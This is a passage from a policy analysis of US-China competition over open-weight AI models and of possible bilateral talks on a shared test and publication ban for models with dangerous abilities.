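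Jamison (2026) argues in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* that Washington should treat Chinese closure as an opportunity and make American AI the platform everyone else uses. Jamison wants wide access to American products, which does not require open weights. After the June order, though, a foreign government has good reason to prefer a model that Washington can't switch off.

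The precedent has a weakness, because American laboratories published open models after R1 in response to a Chinese competitor that was winning users. They would have less reason to publish if Beijing removed that competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the July statement in favour of open weights, and that week they were lobbying in Washington against Chinese open models. Companies that sell chips or cloud services, such as Nvidia and Amazon, are more likely to publish because they earn money whenever anyone runs a model. They could also meet the demand, whereas Moonshot lacked the capacity and had to stop taking new subscribers for a while after it launched Kimi K3.

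An early sign would be an American open-weight model overtaking the best Chinese one before any Chinese restriction takes effect. Start-ups would then switch suppliers at modest cost, and American cloud companies would gain customers. Restricting Chinese models would do little for Beijing's security, because attackers would only have to wait a few months for an American equivalent.

### An agreed rule on the most dangerous models

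The two governments could instead agree on a list of dangerous abilities, then on a common test for them, and finally on a ban on publishing the weights of any model that fails the test, though so far they have only begun to talk.

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. The American side raised misuse and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two leaders wanted to resume talks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials held a first round of the new talks just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September.

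During that visit, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the new reporting channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails, because he wanted to keep America's lead.

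Under MacCarthy's version of the rule, independent auditors would test every model for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and websites such as Hugging Face would host only models that passed. The auditors would have to test open models with their safeguards removed, since users can remove them. OpenAI did something close to this before it published gpt-oss, retraining the model to behave badly and measuring what it could do. Biology may be the easiest place to start. Another ChinaFile contributor thinks the two countries might agree to screen orders for synthetic DNA, because neither wants terrorists to have a bioweapon.

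Geopolitechs lists the Chinese objections to a deal: many Chinese analysts doubt that a country that restricts chips wants safety for its own sake, inspections of unpublished models could become a cover for spying, and Congress or the next president could abandon the agreement. A rule against publishing weights avoids some of these problems, because anyone can see when a company breaks it. If Washington abandoned the agreement, Beijing could let its companies resume publishing the next day.

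The hardest problem is that the bargain would be lopsided. American companies already keep their strongest models closed, so the United States would give up very little, while China would give up part of its main advantage abroad. The United States would probably have to offer something more, such as looser chip controls, and it has shown little interest in loosening them as part of a deal.

Beijing also worries that a deal between two powers would weaken its claim to speak for developing countries. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators even attribute the talks to American alarm at the AI partnerships China formed in July with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South. The easier terms for members of its cooperation organisation could reduce that worry. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear power. Beijing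 could similarly promise members access to models that pass the test if they observe the limits on the rest. Its current promise is vaguer and has no specific conditions.

An early sign of progress would be a joint list of dangerous abilities, or one government acting on a warning the other sent through the incident channel. Such an agreement would also complicate the forecast. If MOFCOM had to test leading models and could block their publication, China would be at level 3, and the forecast would count this as a Chinese restriction even though Beijing had agreed to it rather than retaliated.
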